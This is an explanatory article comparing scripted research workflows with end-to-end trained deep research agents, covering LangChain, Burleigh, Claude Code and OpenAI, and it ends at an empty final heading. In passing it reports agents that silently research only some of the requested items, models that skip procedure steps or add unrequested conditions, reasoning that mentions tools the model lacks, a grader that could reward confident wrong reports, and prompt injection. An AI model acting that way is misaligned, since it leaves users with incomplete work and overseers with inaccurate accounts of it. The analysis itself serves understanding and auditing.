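# Deep research agents: scripted workflows, end-to-end training, and what each means for reliability and oversight

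## Background: two ways to build a research agent

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads and reasons over many sources, and returns a cited answer or report. A single run takes minutes, sometimes hours. Google launched one in December 2024 and OpenAI followed in February 2025. People use them for literature reviews, competitor analysis, debugging code against recent documentation, and other work that is largely looking things up.

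*Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides a deep research agent's work into four parts: planning queries, acquiring information, managing the memory of what the search has found, and writing the answer. A second survey titled *Deep Research*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes the same activity but treats turning each sub-goal into search queries as a separate stage. A deep research agent can search again based on what it has just read, whereas in the older technique of retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches a batch of documents and a model answers from them.

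Every deep research agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which on its own only produces text. To do anything else, such as search the web, open a page or run code, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to other software. The software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The scaffold includes the prompts (the written instructions to the model), the tools, any memory the system keeps, limits on time or steps, and any fixed order of steps.

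Many models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. The trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. The trace is the part of the trajectory that the system records and that a user or auditor can read, and it can be much smaller. For example, a sample program in Google's *Agente Deep Research do Gemini*, the Portuguese edition of a developer guide, has a setting called "thinking_summaries" that gives developers a summary of the reasoning.

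### Workflows and agents

Research systems differ in whether code or a model determines the next step. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts systems by this criterion. In workflows, models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths". In agents, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the post for defining its terms, complaining that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Because "deep research agent" is the common name for both kinds of system, two narrower terms are useful. In a scripted workflow, human-written code determines which step comes next and the model carries out each step. In a model-run loop, the model chooses what to do after each result and when to stop.

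Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they offer predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. Agents cost more and their early errors can compound, so Anthropic advises testing them extensively in a closed environment and setting a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The border is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In "orchestrator-workers", which Anthropic classes as a workflow, a central model breaks up the task during the run and assigns the pieces to other model runs, or subagents. In another workflow pattern, a second model evaluates the results so far and decides whether more searching is worthwhile. Code fixes the general structure in both cases, but a model decides what work to do and how much. Anthropic gives search tasks as an example of each.

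### Where the designs came from

Both approaches predate the products. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a text-only browser. The model could issue ten commands, including searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. The scaffold ignored any other output but still counted it towards the action limit, which was 100 in the tests. When browsing ended, the scaffold gave the model the question and its saved quotations and prompted it to answer. The scaffold therefore fixed the two phases, browsing and then answering, while the model chose its actions during browsing.

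The researchers trained the model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged two answers to the same question. The best version imitated the demonstrations and wrote 64 answers to each question, from which a second model, built to predict human preferences, chose one. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning, the method behind today's trained agents, gave a smaller gain than this selection and added little when combined with it. The quotations were there so that judges could check the answers without researching every claim themselves.

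A year later, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described in *ReAct* a model-run loop that required no further training. They put a handful of worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model. In each example, a person had written a thought, an action and the action's result, repeating the sequence until they reached the answer. The model continued the pattern, using three commands to search and read Wikipedia.

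ReAct's scores were mixed. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning without search. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9% and the model without search scored 56.3%. The errors differed more than the scores. The researchers labelled a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand. They attributed 56% of the failures from reasoning without search to invented facts or reasoning steps, but none of ReAct's. The most common problem for ReAct was bad reasoning, which accounted for 47% of its failures and included getting stuck repeating the same thought and search.

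Yao and colleagues also claimed that people could read the written thoughts to understand the basis of the model's decisions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later examined planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, and attributed ReAct's success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. The result may not apply to web research, which is quite different from household games, but a sensible thought printed next to an action is weak evidence that the thought produced the action.

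Google's Deep Research, released in December 2024, combined the two designs from the start. Citron (2024) explains in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* that the system first writes a research plan, which the user can revise or approve. It then searches, reads, and searches again based on what it has learned, repeating this several times before it writes the report. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* adds that the company trained its models for this kind of multi-step planning, and that the model itself determines which parts of the plan can run in parallel. A separate task manager, written in ordinary code, tracks progress so that one failed call does not force a restart.

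### Who chooses the step, and what the training covered

Research agents differ in two ways that discussions often treat as a single choice between "scripted" and "trained". The first is whether code or the model chooses the next step. The second is whether anyone trained the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, on the whole research task, or the developer gave instructions to a general-purpose model.

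Training on the whole task now mostly means reinforcement learning. The model tries to answer each question, usually several times, taking a different path each time. A grader, which can be a simple program or another model, scores each result. If the question has one correct answer, the grader only needs to compare the model's answer with it; for an open-ended report, it uses a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy, completeness and citation quality. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning and tool calls in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This repeats over a large set of questions. Developers call the training end-to-end when the reward depends on the final result and the model learns searching, reading and writing together. Nobody has to tell the model which searches were good. In a talk that OpenAI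 (2025) published on its user forum, the researchers Isa Fulford and Edward Sun said that habits such as correcting errors and trying several strategies emerge from this process. They contrasted it with prompting, where a developer writes instructions and hopes the model will follow them.

Two questions with two answers each make four combinations, and all four exist.

| | General-purpose model, with instructions | Weights trained on the result of the whole task |
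|---|---|---|
| Code chooses the next step | First version of LangChain's Open Deep Research | Rewrite-Retrieve-Read (query writer only) |
| Model chooses the next step | ReAct with PaLM-540B | OpenAI's deep research |

The first version of the open-source research program from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, led a general-purpose model through a fixed sequence of steps. Rewrite-Retrieve-Read is the hardest entry to classify. It always follows the steps in its name: it rewrites the question as search queries, retrieves documents, then reads them and answers. But Shi and colleagues describe using reinforcement learning to train the component that writes the queries, rewarding it only when the documents it finds enable a model to answer correctly. The training signal therefore comes from the end of the task, though only one part of the system learns from it. WebGPT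 is closest to the bottom right-hand cell, although its best version learned by imitation.

How much of a run an outsider can describe in advance depends on who chooses the steps. The training determines where the system's habits are stored. A developer who prompts a general-purpose model writes instructions that others can read and edit. Reinforcement learning stores its results in the model's weights, which nobody can read in the same way.

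### One question, two designs

Fulford and Sun also disclosed one of the questions OpenAI trained its model on. It asks for the title of a paper published at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, between 2018 and 2023. The paper's first two authors are affiliated with Google Research, the third with New York University, and the last with both Google Research and Brown University.

The forum's transcript garbles the answer as a paper on "synthetic neural learning". The paper is *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021). Its four authors' affiliations match the question exactly, and it appeared in conference proceedings in November 2021, so the venue and date match too.

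Suppose a simple scripted workflow receives this question. The model writes five searches, code runs them all at once, and the model writes an answer from whatever comes back. The searches might combine "EMNLP" with the three institutions, ask for lists of accepted papers, and look for language researchers with posts at both Google and Brown. The last search could well turn up Ellie Pavlick. The obvious next step is to look through Pavlick's EMNLP papers, but the plan contains no such search because the model wrote the plan before her name appeared. The code moves on to the writing step regardless, and the model has to admit failure or guess.

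Shi and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of plans made in one go. Such plans treat searches as independent, but in many real questions a later search depends on the result of an earlier one.

A model-run loop can begin with the same search and find the same name. The model then searches for Pavlick's papers, opens the likely ones and compares the affiliations on the first page of each. If the third author comes from the wrong university, it goes back to the list. According to a footnote in the right paper, its third author, Tal Linzen, did the work while visiting Google, so a careless reader could assign all four authors to Google. An author may also have changed jobs since 2021, so their current web page may show a different employer. The model can deal with either problem by opening another page, because it chooses each step after seeing the last result.

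Fulford and Sun described another method, which is to write a program that collects the conference's papers for the whole period, extract the authors' names, and then look up where each author worked. Either method could succeed, and neither the question nor the scaffold determines which one a trained model will use.

A programmer could repair this script. A second round of searches would probably be enough here, and a script written specially for questions about conference papers might well be cheaper and more dependable than any loop. But each repair sets the number of rounds, or the type of question, in advance, so a script with three rounds fails on a question that needs four.

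Loops fail in other ways, such as ReAct's repeated searches. At the forum, the researchers described another failure. If a user asks the model to research 50 different things, they said, "it might only research 10", which they attributed to the limited amount of text the model can hold at once.

### Predictability and auditability

Predictability is how much anyone can say about a run before it starts, and auditability is how much they can establish about it afterward.

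Before the five-search script runs, a developer can state the order of the steps, the number of searches and, roughly, the cost. Nobody knows beforehand what the pages will contain or which of them the model will rely on. A page may also contain a prompt injection, which is text in a web page or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. In a strict script, an injection can corrupt the content of a step but cannot add a new step.

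Developers can predict less about a run when a model controls the loop, but the scaffold's limits still hold whatever the model has learned. Before a test of WebGPT, anyone could predict that it would take at most 100 actions, each from the list of ten. A developer who has watched an agent complete thousands of runs can also estimate its average cost and error rate, but cannot list the steps of the next run.

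Being able to predict what an agent will do is separate from being able to check afterwards what it did. If a company ran a strict script and kept only the finished report, everybody would know the program's steps beforehand, but nobody could later tell which pages it had opened or which results the model had passed over. ReAct is close to the opposite case. Its searches could not be listed in advance, but a complete log of thoughts, actions and results shows what the model wrote and did at every step. Training alone does not change this, because a trained model's tool calls still pass through the scaffold, which can record them all.

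Tool-call logs show which searches the system ran and which pages it opened. They give much less evidence of why, so an auditor who wants the reasons has to fall back on the chain of thought, if the trace includes it. A reader can check whether a cited page supports a sentence in the report without any trace, provided the page is still online and unchanged.

OpenAI and Google now both give users some predictability through a research plan. In February 2026, OpenAI added a plan that users can edit before the run and the option to change direction midway (MacRumors, 2026). According to the product's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can also watch the progress live and change which sources the system may use. Google's *Deep Research Max*, from April 2026, lets developers review and refine the plan before the agent begins. But a plan written in ordinary language is one more instruction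 to the model, so unless code enforces it, a user who approves a plan with 50 items still has to check how many the agent researched.

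## LangChain's Open Deep Research: a pipeline rewritten as an agent

One of the simplest scripted workflows is deep-research, an open-source program by David Zhang. The software index Ecosyste.ms (2025) dates it to 4 February 2025, two days after OpenAI launched its product of the same name. Zhang said it offered the same capability "without paying $200", the monthly price at the time for the subscription that included OpenAI's version.

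### Counting the searches in advance

The user sets the breadth, which is the number of search queries in the first round, and the depth, which is the number of rounds. Suppose they are 4 and 2. The model first asks the user up to three clarifying questions. It then writes four queries, which the code sends to a search service in parallel. From each set of results, the model extracts up to three findings, or "learnings", and suggests follow-up questions. The code halves the breadth, rounding up, subtracts one from the depth, and repeats the search step for each of the four queries, using the follow-up questions from that query's results as the new topic. The model writes two new queries for each. After this round the depth reaches zero, so the searching stops and the model writes a report from all the learnings.

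That makes 4 searches in the first round and 4 × 2 = 8 in the second, for a total of 12. If b₁ is the chosen breadth and each later b is half the one before, rounded up, the total is b₁ + b₁b₂ + b₁b₂b₃ and so on, with one term for each round. Adding a third round would raise the total from 12 to 20, and doubling the breadth instead would raise it to 40. These are maximums, because the prompt allows the model to write fewer queries if the question is clear.

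The user therefore knows the order of the steps, the stopping point and the rough cost in advance. In *The Agent Deep Dive*, Maierhöfer traced a run that used OpenAI's o3-mini model, took about three and a half minutes and cost about $0.71. The program has fewer than 500 lines, and the trace showed every search and model call in the run. On the same question, OpenAI's product took about six minutes and wrote a report seven times as long. Maierhöfer could not determine how much that report cost.

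The code does not guarantee the quality of what the model writes at each step. A vague query still uses up one of the 12 searches, and the next two searches on that branch start from whatever it found. Branches do not share findings until the report, so two may search for the same thing. No step checks whether the program already has the answer.

The second round lets the program follow a lead, such as Ellie Pavlick's name in the EMNLP question, but only if the model writes a follow-up question about it.

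Several other systems are of this type. STORM, from Stanford University, writes Wikipedia-style articles by simulating interviews about a topic, drafting an outline and then filling in the sections. GPT Researcher, another open-source project, has a deep research mode with a similar tree of queries. According to its documentation, a run takes about five minutes and costs about $0.40.

*A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (Prateek, 2025) describes an agent that also lets the user set breadth and depth, but a model divides the topic into a tree of subtopics before any searching starts. In one test, the question was about the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, but the model added a subtopic on George Soros and another comparing Soros with Buffett. The limits on the tree's size did not stop the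 model from spending part of the budget on someone who was not in the question.

### Three versions of one system

LangChain's Open Deep Research began as a script too. Lance Martin, who built it, had found agents frustrating in 2023, when models were unreliable at writing tool calls and could process only a little text at once, so the first version, released in late 2024, avoided tool calling. One model call turned the user's request into a list of report sections. Workers then researched and wrote all the sections in parallel, and the code joined the results.

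By early 2025 models had become better at tool calling, but the script made no tool calls and so could not benefit. Nor could it use the ready-made tools that developers were publishing through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. The script also divided every request into report sections, even when that didn't suit the question. Because the workers wrote their sections at the same time, the reports were sometimes disjointed.

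Martin's second version gave tools to a supervisor model and let it plan the research flexibly. But each subagent still wrote its own section, so the reports remained disjointed. In the third version, subagents only gather material, and a single model call writes the whole report at the end.

For a time LangChain offered the first two versions side by side. The project's README from June 2025, LangChain's *open deep research* (2025), recommended the scripted version "where report quality and accuracy are critical" and the multi-agent version for speed. This was about a month before LangChain announced the third version. By then the scripted version produced its sections one at a time, and the user could revise the plan before approving it. By default it ran two queries per section in each round of searching, for at most two rounds, so a plan with five sections to research would lead to about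 20 searches at most.

LangChain's July 2025 announcement, *Open Deep Research*, describes three phases in a fixed order. In the first, a model asks the user for any missing context and condenses the conversation into a research brief. In the second, a supervisor decides how many subagents to start and gives each a subtopic. Each subagent searches in its own model-run loop and returns a cleaned-up summary. The supervisor compares the summaries with the brief and can start more subagents to fill gaps. The third phase is writing the report.

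LangChain had also tried giving all the research to a single agent. Asked to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety, the agent searched for all three at once and received the results as one long text. It then had to keep track of three lines of research while writing each new query. Single agents with several topics also tended to run fewer searches on each before stopping.

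Martin presents the history as an example of the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. On this view, developers add structure to make up for a model's weaknesses and should remove it as models improve. The move away from a fixed search plan fits this view well. The last change fits less well, because it replaced one rule about writing with a better one. Subagents no longer write, and writing is now a single compulsory step at the end.

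Other limits also stayed in the code. A Chinese-language walkthrough, *LangChain 的 open deep research调研*, gives the defaults as five subagents at a time, three rounds of reflection and follow-up by the supervisor, and five rounds of tool calls in each research step. If every round started five subagents and each used its full allowance, a run would involve 15 subagents and 75 rounds of tool calls, and a single round can contain several searches. A simple question might need only one subagent. As with Zhang's program, the developer knows the maximum in advance, but here it is so far above what a simple question needs that it is a poor predictor of the next run's cost.

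### What a score of 43.5 means

Martin reports that the third version scored 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench, which put it in the top ten at the time. To build the test, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) filtered about 96,000 queries to a chatbot with web search down to some 44,000 that called for deep research. They used these to decide how many tasks each of 22 fields should have. Specialists then proposed the tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English.

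The main score comes from a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each task, it decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth, following the instructions and readability, and writes detailed criteria for each. It then marks two reports against the criteria: the one being tested, and a reference report that Google's Deep Research wrote in about April 2025. The score is the tested report's share of the combined marks:

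score = 100 × tested / (tested + reference)

A score of 50 therefore means the judge rated the two reports equally, and LangChain's score of 43.5 means its reports earned roughly 77% of the reference reports' marks.

| System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Deep Research, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.88 | Du and colleagues |
| OpenAI's deep research | 46.98 | Du and colleagues |
| LangChain's third version | 43.5 | Martin |
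| Perplexity's Deep Research | 42.25 | Du and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a search tool | 40.67 | Du and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool | 35.12 | Du and colleagues |
| Prateek's tree, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.72 | Prateek |

Three of the systems in the table use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prateek's tree, with a depth of 2 and a breadth of 5, did no better than the same model with an ordinary search tool. Google's own system scored 14 points higher, but Google had trained its models for research, so the scaffold may not explain the difference. Different people also ran these tests at different times.

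The score of 43.5 is also not evidence that rewriting the script improved the reports. Martin gives no scores for the first two versions, although the June README included a command for comparing them. The score depends on the model too. The benchmark's repository, *deep research bench*, records that its maintainers ran LangChain's system with GPT-4.1 in August 2025. By early 2026, a ranking from Onyx, which placed its own agent first with 54.92, listed LangChain's system at 50.60 with GPT-5 and a search service called Gensee. That is seven points more than Martin reported, but both the model and the search service had changed.

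The judge scores the text of a report without opening the pages it cites. A separate part of the benchmark uses a smaller Gemini model to check whether each cited page supports the statement attached to it. Google's system came first on report quality and averaged 111 supported citations per task, far more than any other. But only 81% of its citations passed the check, compared with 90% for Perplexity's.

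Neither part examines how the agent searched. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) criticises the benchmark for this, arguing that a final report does not adequately reflect an agent's ability to reason and find information. Du and colleagues left the search process out because the commercial products do not reveal their internal reasoning and retrieval, so the report is the main thing an outsider can assess. Zhang's and LangChain's systems run on the user's own computer and can log every step, but a benchmark that has to include OpenAI's and Google's products cannot depend on such logs.

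### A long script that was hard to follow

LangChain's ranking on this benchmark inspired Tyler Burleigh, a research scientist, to build a similar system for academic literature. Burleigh started in late 2025 and describes the result in *Build Capabilities, Not Factories*. The first attempt was a pipeline that clarified the question, searched, summarised, wrote a synthesis and validated it. Whenever a report disappointed, Burleigh added to the pipeline, such as a step to verify sources, a rule for flagging unsupported claims or another setting. After months of work, the pipeline had more than 10,000 lines of code and dozens of settings, and its reports were "pretty good, but not great".

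The pipeline did leave one important choice to a model. According to its documentation, *Deep Research Workflow*, a supervisor model could start another round of searching if it found gaps, up to a maximum number of rounds.

Over a weekend in March 2026, Burleigh rebuilt the system as an extension to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The new version has four small tools that search, download papers, look up publication details, and keep a database of sources, findings and gaps. A prompt of about 500 lines describes good research practice, such as following the citations in key papers and checking the coverage of sources before writing. The model decides what to do and when to stop.

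Burleigh ran both systems on the same questions and judged the new reports at least as good. The judgment was informal and relied on Burleigh's personal expertise in subjects such as the "uncanny valley", the unease that almost-human figures can cause. The systems also differed in more than design. Better models had appeared in November and December 2025, and Burleigh could put months of experience with the pipeline into the new prompt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model-run loop writes better reports, though it is decent evidence that a useful research agent no longer takes months to build.

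More surprisingly, Burleigh found the agent far easier to observe and reason about than the pipeline, which had remained opaque even with a record of every step and sub-step. Whether a scripted system is auditable depends on how long and complicated the script is. A reader can work through Zhang's 500 lines and two settings and predict what a run will do, but few people could do that with 10,000 lines and dozens of interacting settings. Even a complete log is of limited use to somebody who cannot tell which rule produced the bad result.

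Burleigh judges as a developer trying to improve a system. An auditor may want something else, such as proof that the system compared every claim with its source. In the pipeline, code can make that check run every time. In the new version, the research method is guidance for the model, so the auditor has to read the record of each run to find out whether the model followed it.

Burleigh still recommends a pipeline when the model is too weak to manage a process of ten or more steps without skipping some or forgetting what it has tried, as many small, cheap models still are. Burleigh thinks the pipeline was the right design for the models of late 2025. Burleigh also recommends one when speed matters more than quality, because a script that sends all its searches at once can return an adequate answer in 30 seconds, while an agent stops to consider each result. As a compromise, Burleigh suggests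 having a strong model direct the research and cheaper ones do the summarising.

### Letting the user or the model write the script

Burleigh's pipeline was inflexible partly because its developer had to foresee every kind of question. *Universal Deep Research* (Belcak and Molchanov, 2025) describes an NVIDIA prototype in which the user writes the procedure in ordinary language, preferably as a numbered list. A model translates the procedure into a program, which runs the research and calls the model only where the procedure requires it, for example to summarise a page or rank results.

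The translation caused most of the trouble. When the researchers let a model write the program freely, it skipped steps, took shortcuts and added conditions the user had not set. This happened with every model they tried. Translating each step separately was also fragile. They got better results by having the model write the whole program in one pass, with a comment above each block of code naming the step it carried out.

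Belcak and Molchanov call the resulting code "fully interpretable and auditable by the user". Its comments make it easy to compare the program with the instructions, but only for a user who reads code. The researchers say that the earlier errors are now rare, without giving a rate, and warn that the program can still depart from an ambiguous instruction. The user can stop a run but cannot redirect it, so they have to provide for every decision when writing the procedure. Even users who liked this degree of control found it tedious to write a procedure good enough for all their questions. The researchers therefore recommend supplying a library of ready-made procedures that users can adapt.

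In May 2026 Anthropic released dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature in which Claude itself writes a program that starts and coordinates subagents, and separate software runs it. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that in long tasks Claude sometimes stops early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Claude also tends to prefer its own findings when checking them, and can gradually lose track of the original goal. A loop in the program can start a separate subagent for each of the 50 items.

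According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves the script of every run, so the user can read it or compare it with an earlier one. Claude Code also blocks the script from using the clock or random numbers, so that a relaunched run makes the same calls to subagents.

Claude Code includes a ready-made research workflow. Nikola Balic of Steel, which makes browser software for AI agents, had Claude reconstruct the workflow's script from the June 2026 version of the program. According to Balic's *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, the script splits the question into five angles, runs one search for each, and extracts claims from the pages it finds. Three subagents try to refute each claim selected for checking, and the script drops any claim that two of them reject.

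One run was on the question of whether LoRA, a way of retraining a model with fewer resources, works as well as full retraining for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The script's structure accounts for all 98 subagents used: one to split the question, five to search, 16 to read pages, 75 to check 25 claims three times each, and one to write the report. This reconstruction may not be exact, because 16 pages is one more than the limit Balic reports. The finished report acknowledged that the evidence on the largest models was limited. The script had no second round in which to look for more, though Zhang's much smaller program could have run one.

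## OpenAI's deep research: what is known about its training

Balic could account for all 98 subagents in the Claude Code run because a script set their number. OpenAI's deep research has no such script, and the model chooses its own searches based on what it learned in training. An outsider who wants to understand its research method therefore has to find out how OpenAI trained it.

Most public information about the training dates from the product's first two months. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), describes "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks", using the same methods as o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report published later that month, adds some detail about the tasks and the grading. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, discussed it on a podcast from the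 venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, recorded about three weeks after the launch. Fulford and Edward Sun gave a talk at OpenAI's forum in March.

| Part of the training | What OpenAI has stated | Source | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | An early version of o3, a more advanced reasoning model than o1 | OpenAI, system card | How this version differed from the o3 it released later |
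| Tools | A browser with a fixed set of actions, and a tool for running Python code | OpenAI, forum talk | The full list of actions |
| Tasks | New browsing datasets, some tasks with known answers and others with rubrics | OpenAI, system card | The number of tasks, their subjects, and the share with known answers |
| Grader | A model that writes a chain of thought before scoring | OpenAI, system card | The rubrics, the weight of each criterion, and how often the grader was wrong |
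| Citations | The team tried to make sure they were correct | Sequoia Capital | How it checked them, and how much they counted |
| Scale | "Large-scale" reinforcement learning | OpenAI, forum talk | The computing power used |

The model could use the browser to search the web, click links and scroll, much as WebGPT could in 2021. It used Python to do calculations and process data in bulk. Sun told OpenAI's forum that the model alternated between reasoning and tool calls, as ReAct did. The model might begin with a plan and end with an outline of how to present the findings.

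The EMNLP question is an example of a task with a known answer. OpenAI also trained the model on safety data, some from o1 and some written for browsing.

Fulford said at the forum that OpenAI's reasoning models are rewarded based on their final answer. If deep research was trained the same way, training reinforced wasteful searches as well as useful ones when the final answer was right. But OpenAI may have added smaller rewards or penalties, such as for report length or the number of tool calls.

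The missing detail matters most for citations. Fulford told the hosts of Sequoia Capital's podcast that the team tried to ensure during training that citations were correct, but that the model could still make mistakes or trust a poor source. A grader could check citations by opening each cited page and comparing it with the sentence in the report. It could also read only the report and check that every claim had a link. The second method would take much less work, but it would reward a model for attaching a plausible link to an unsupported claim. The public record doesn't show which method OpenAI used, if either.

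Tobin called the high-quality datasets one of the hidden keys to the project's success, but outsiders know very little about them. Sun showed the forum one question and said the rest were quite diverse.

### The argument against hand-built graphs

Before rejoining OpenAI, Tobin worked at a startup that built agents as graphs of operations. Each node is a step, and some steps call a language model. The model may choose which branch to follow, but only from those a person has drawn. Tobin told Sequoia Capital that this is a quick way to build a prototype but soon fails in real use. Programmers can't anticipate every situation and draw a branch for it. The models also tend to make poor decisions at the nodes, because they were trained on tasks that only resemble those decisions.

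The EMNLP question shows how a missing branch can make a script fail. Tobin's separate point about poor decisions is an objection to untrained models more than to graphs. Suppose a model must decide at one node whether the search results are good enough to start writing. A general-purpose model may never have been rewarded for stopping at the right moment. A developer could train it to make that decision and still keep the graph, as Rewrite-Retrieve-Read did with its query writer.

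The objection also weakens as general-purpose models improve. Burleigh's 2026 research agent runs its own loop with only a long prompt and four tools, and no extra training. Tobin worked at the startup before models were that good, and gave no figures from the experience.

Tobin instead recommended training a model directly on the outcome the developer wants, since in machine learning "you get what you optimize for". But the training optimises for the grader's score, so if the grader marks confident reports as correct when they are wrong, the model learns to sound confident.

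Fulford did not think a script could be as flexible as a trained model, which reacts to what it finds and changes its strategy. But Fulford also said a graph makes a lot of sense for a very specific and "quite predictable" workflow. Tobin added that developers should not rely on training for hard and fast rules. A rule that the model must never touch a certain database, for example, belongs in human-written code. Their comments support combining the two approaches, which is a much more modest claim than the episode's title.

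Both speakers were promoting a product they led, and neither reported testing the same model both inside a script and in its own loop. Their claims about the product also need some caution. Fulford told the podcast's hosts that users could give the model "loads of different requirements" and it would meet all of them. A month later, the forum's audience heard that it might research only 10 items out of 50. Fulford's concession about predictable workflows is easier to believe because it weakened the speakers' case for their product.

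Both also said they had not expected so many people to use deep research for programming, such as finding the latest documentation for a software package and writing a script with it. The developers had chosen the training tasks and built the tools, but had not foreseen what became one of its main uses.

### What "end-to-end" leaves out

In an influential interpretation of the launch, Alexander Doria's *The Model is the Product* argues that OpenAI trained "an entirely new model" that searches "without any external calls, prompts or orchestration", rather than building a wrapper (a layer of ordinary software) around o3.

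Doria was right that no human-written procedure directed the searches. When a host asked whether developers still had to set up a graph, Fulford replied that the model drove everything. But the system card passage Doria cites for the claim lists searching, clicking and scrolling among the skills the model learned, and each of those actions calls software outside the model. "Entirely new" is also too strong, because the model began as o3, and Fulford told Sequoia Capital that much of its ability to analyse information came from o3's training.

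Deep research also used prompts and orchestration around the research model. According to the talk at OpenAI's forum, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, normally asked the user clarifying questions first. The software then sent the conversation to the research model, regardless of which model the user had selected in the menu. A third model, o3-mini, followed a custom prompt to summarise the research model's chain of thought for the user.

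OpenAI describes further restrictions in the system card. A blocklist outside the model helped protect personal information, and the software did not let the model construct its own web addresses. The Python tool ran in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) with no internet access.

The product's overall order was therefore fixed, with clarification first, then research and a report. LangChain's third version has a similar outline. The main difference is that OpenAI's model did both the research and the writing, and a reward for the finished result could shape both. For example, a badly organised report could count against how the model had searched.

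"End-to-end" training therefore ran from the request the research model received to the finished report. The model learned what to search for, which pages to open, what to calculate, when to stop, and how to write and cite. OpenAI has not said that it used the quality of finished reports to improve GPT-4o's clarifying questions. Fulford said the team added these questions because people rarely put every detail in their first message and might otherwise wait half an hour for the wrong report. If GPT-4o failed to ask about something important, the research model had to work from an incomplete request.

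This arrangement made parts of a run predictable. OpenAI could say beforehand which actions were available, which were forbidden, and that a clarifying question would normally come first, but it could not list the searches. During the run, a sidebar showed the user the sources and a summary of the steps. o3-mini wrote the summary, although another model had done the work. How far anyone can trust such reasoning is a separate problem.

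The model's descriptions of its own abilities were also unreliable, despite its training with tools. External testers found passages in its chain of thought that referred to tools or capabilities it did not have. Only a record of its tool calls could show whether it had used a tool it mentioned.

### The launch results

OpenAI reported that deep research correctly answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The next best model in OpenAI's comparison, o3-mini at a high reasoning setting, scored 13.0% on the questions without images, and o1 scored 9.1% on the full set.

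A commenter in *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggested that tools might explain most of the gap, because only deep research could browse and run code. Someone pointed out in reply that teaching the model to use tools was much of the purpose of the training, so a test without them would be misleading. The score reasonably measures the product, but it can't be used to determine how much of the gain came from the training and how much from having a search engine.

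A better comparison arrived in April 2025, when OpenAI released a lighter version of deep research based on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The Decoder's *Deep research feature now available to free ChatGPT users* reproduced OpenAI's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. All four systems in this table had tools:

| Underlying model | Ordinary model with browsing and Python | Deep research version |
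|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| o4-mini | 28.3% | 45.6% |

The research version gained less than two points with o3 and about 17 with o4-mini. One explanation is that a stronger model needs less special training to search well. But deep research used an early version of o3, and OpenAI may have improved o3's browsing before releasing it. If so, the training added more than the first row shows.

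OpenAI also reported results on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that can require browsing, images and code. Deep research answered 67.36% correctly on a single attempt, compared with a previous best of 63.64%. When OpenAI ran each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 72.57%. On the hardest questions, it rose from 47.6% to 58.03%, so a single run on those questions could easily give a different answer from the most common one. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, so it blocked several websites during the test.

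In an internal test, specialists in various fields judged whether the agent had completed expert-level tasks. The pass rate rose as OpenAI raised the maximum number of tool calls. With this limit, OpenAI's software could cap the length of a run even though the model chose the steps. The pass rate was also more closely correlated with a task's estimated economic value than with the number of hours a person would need. A user therefore cannot judge whether the agent will succeed just from how long the task would take a person.

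The developers needed specialists because they could not always judge the answers themselves. Fulford said at OpenAI's forum that the team read trajectories from medical questions without necessarily knowing whether the output was medically accurate. Although the team could see the model's full reasoning and tool calls, far more than any user could, it still needed a doctor to check the answer.

### Weaknesses OpenAI admitted

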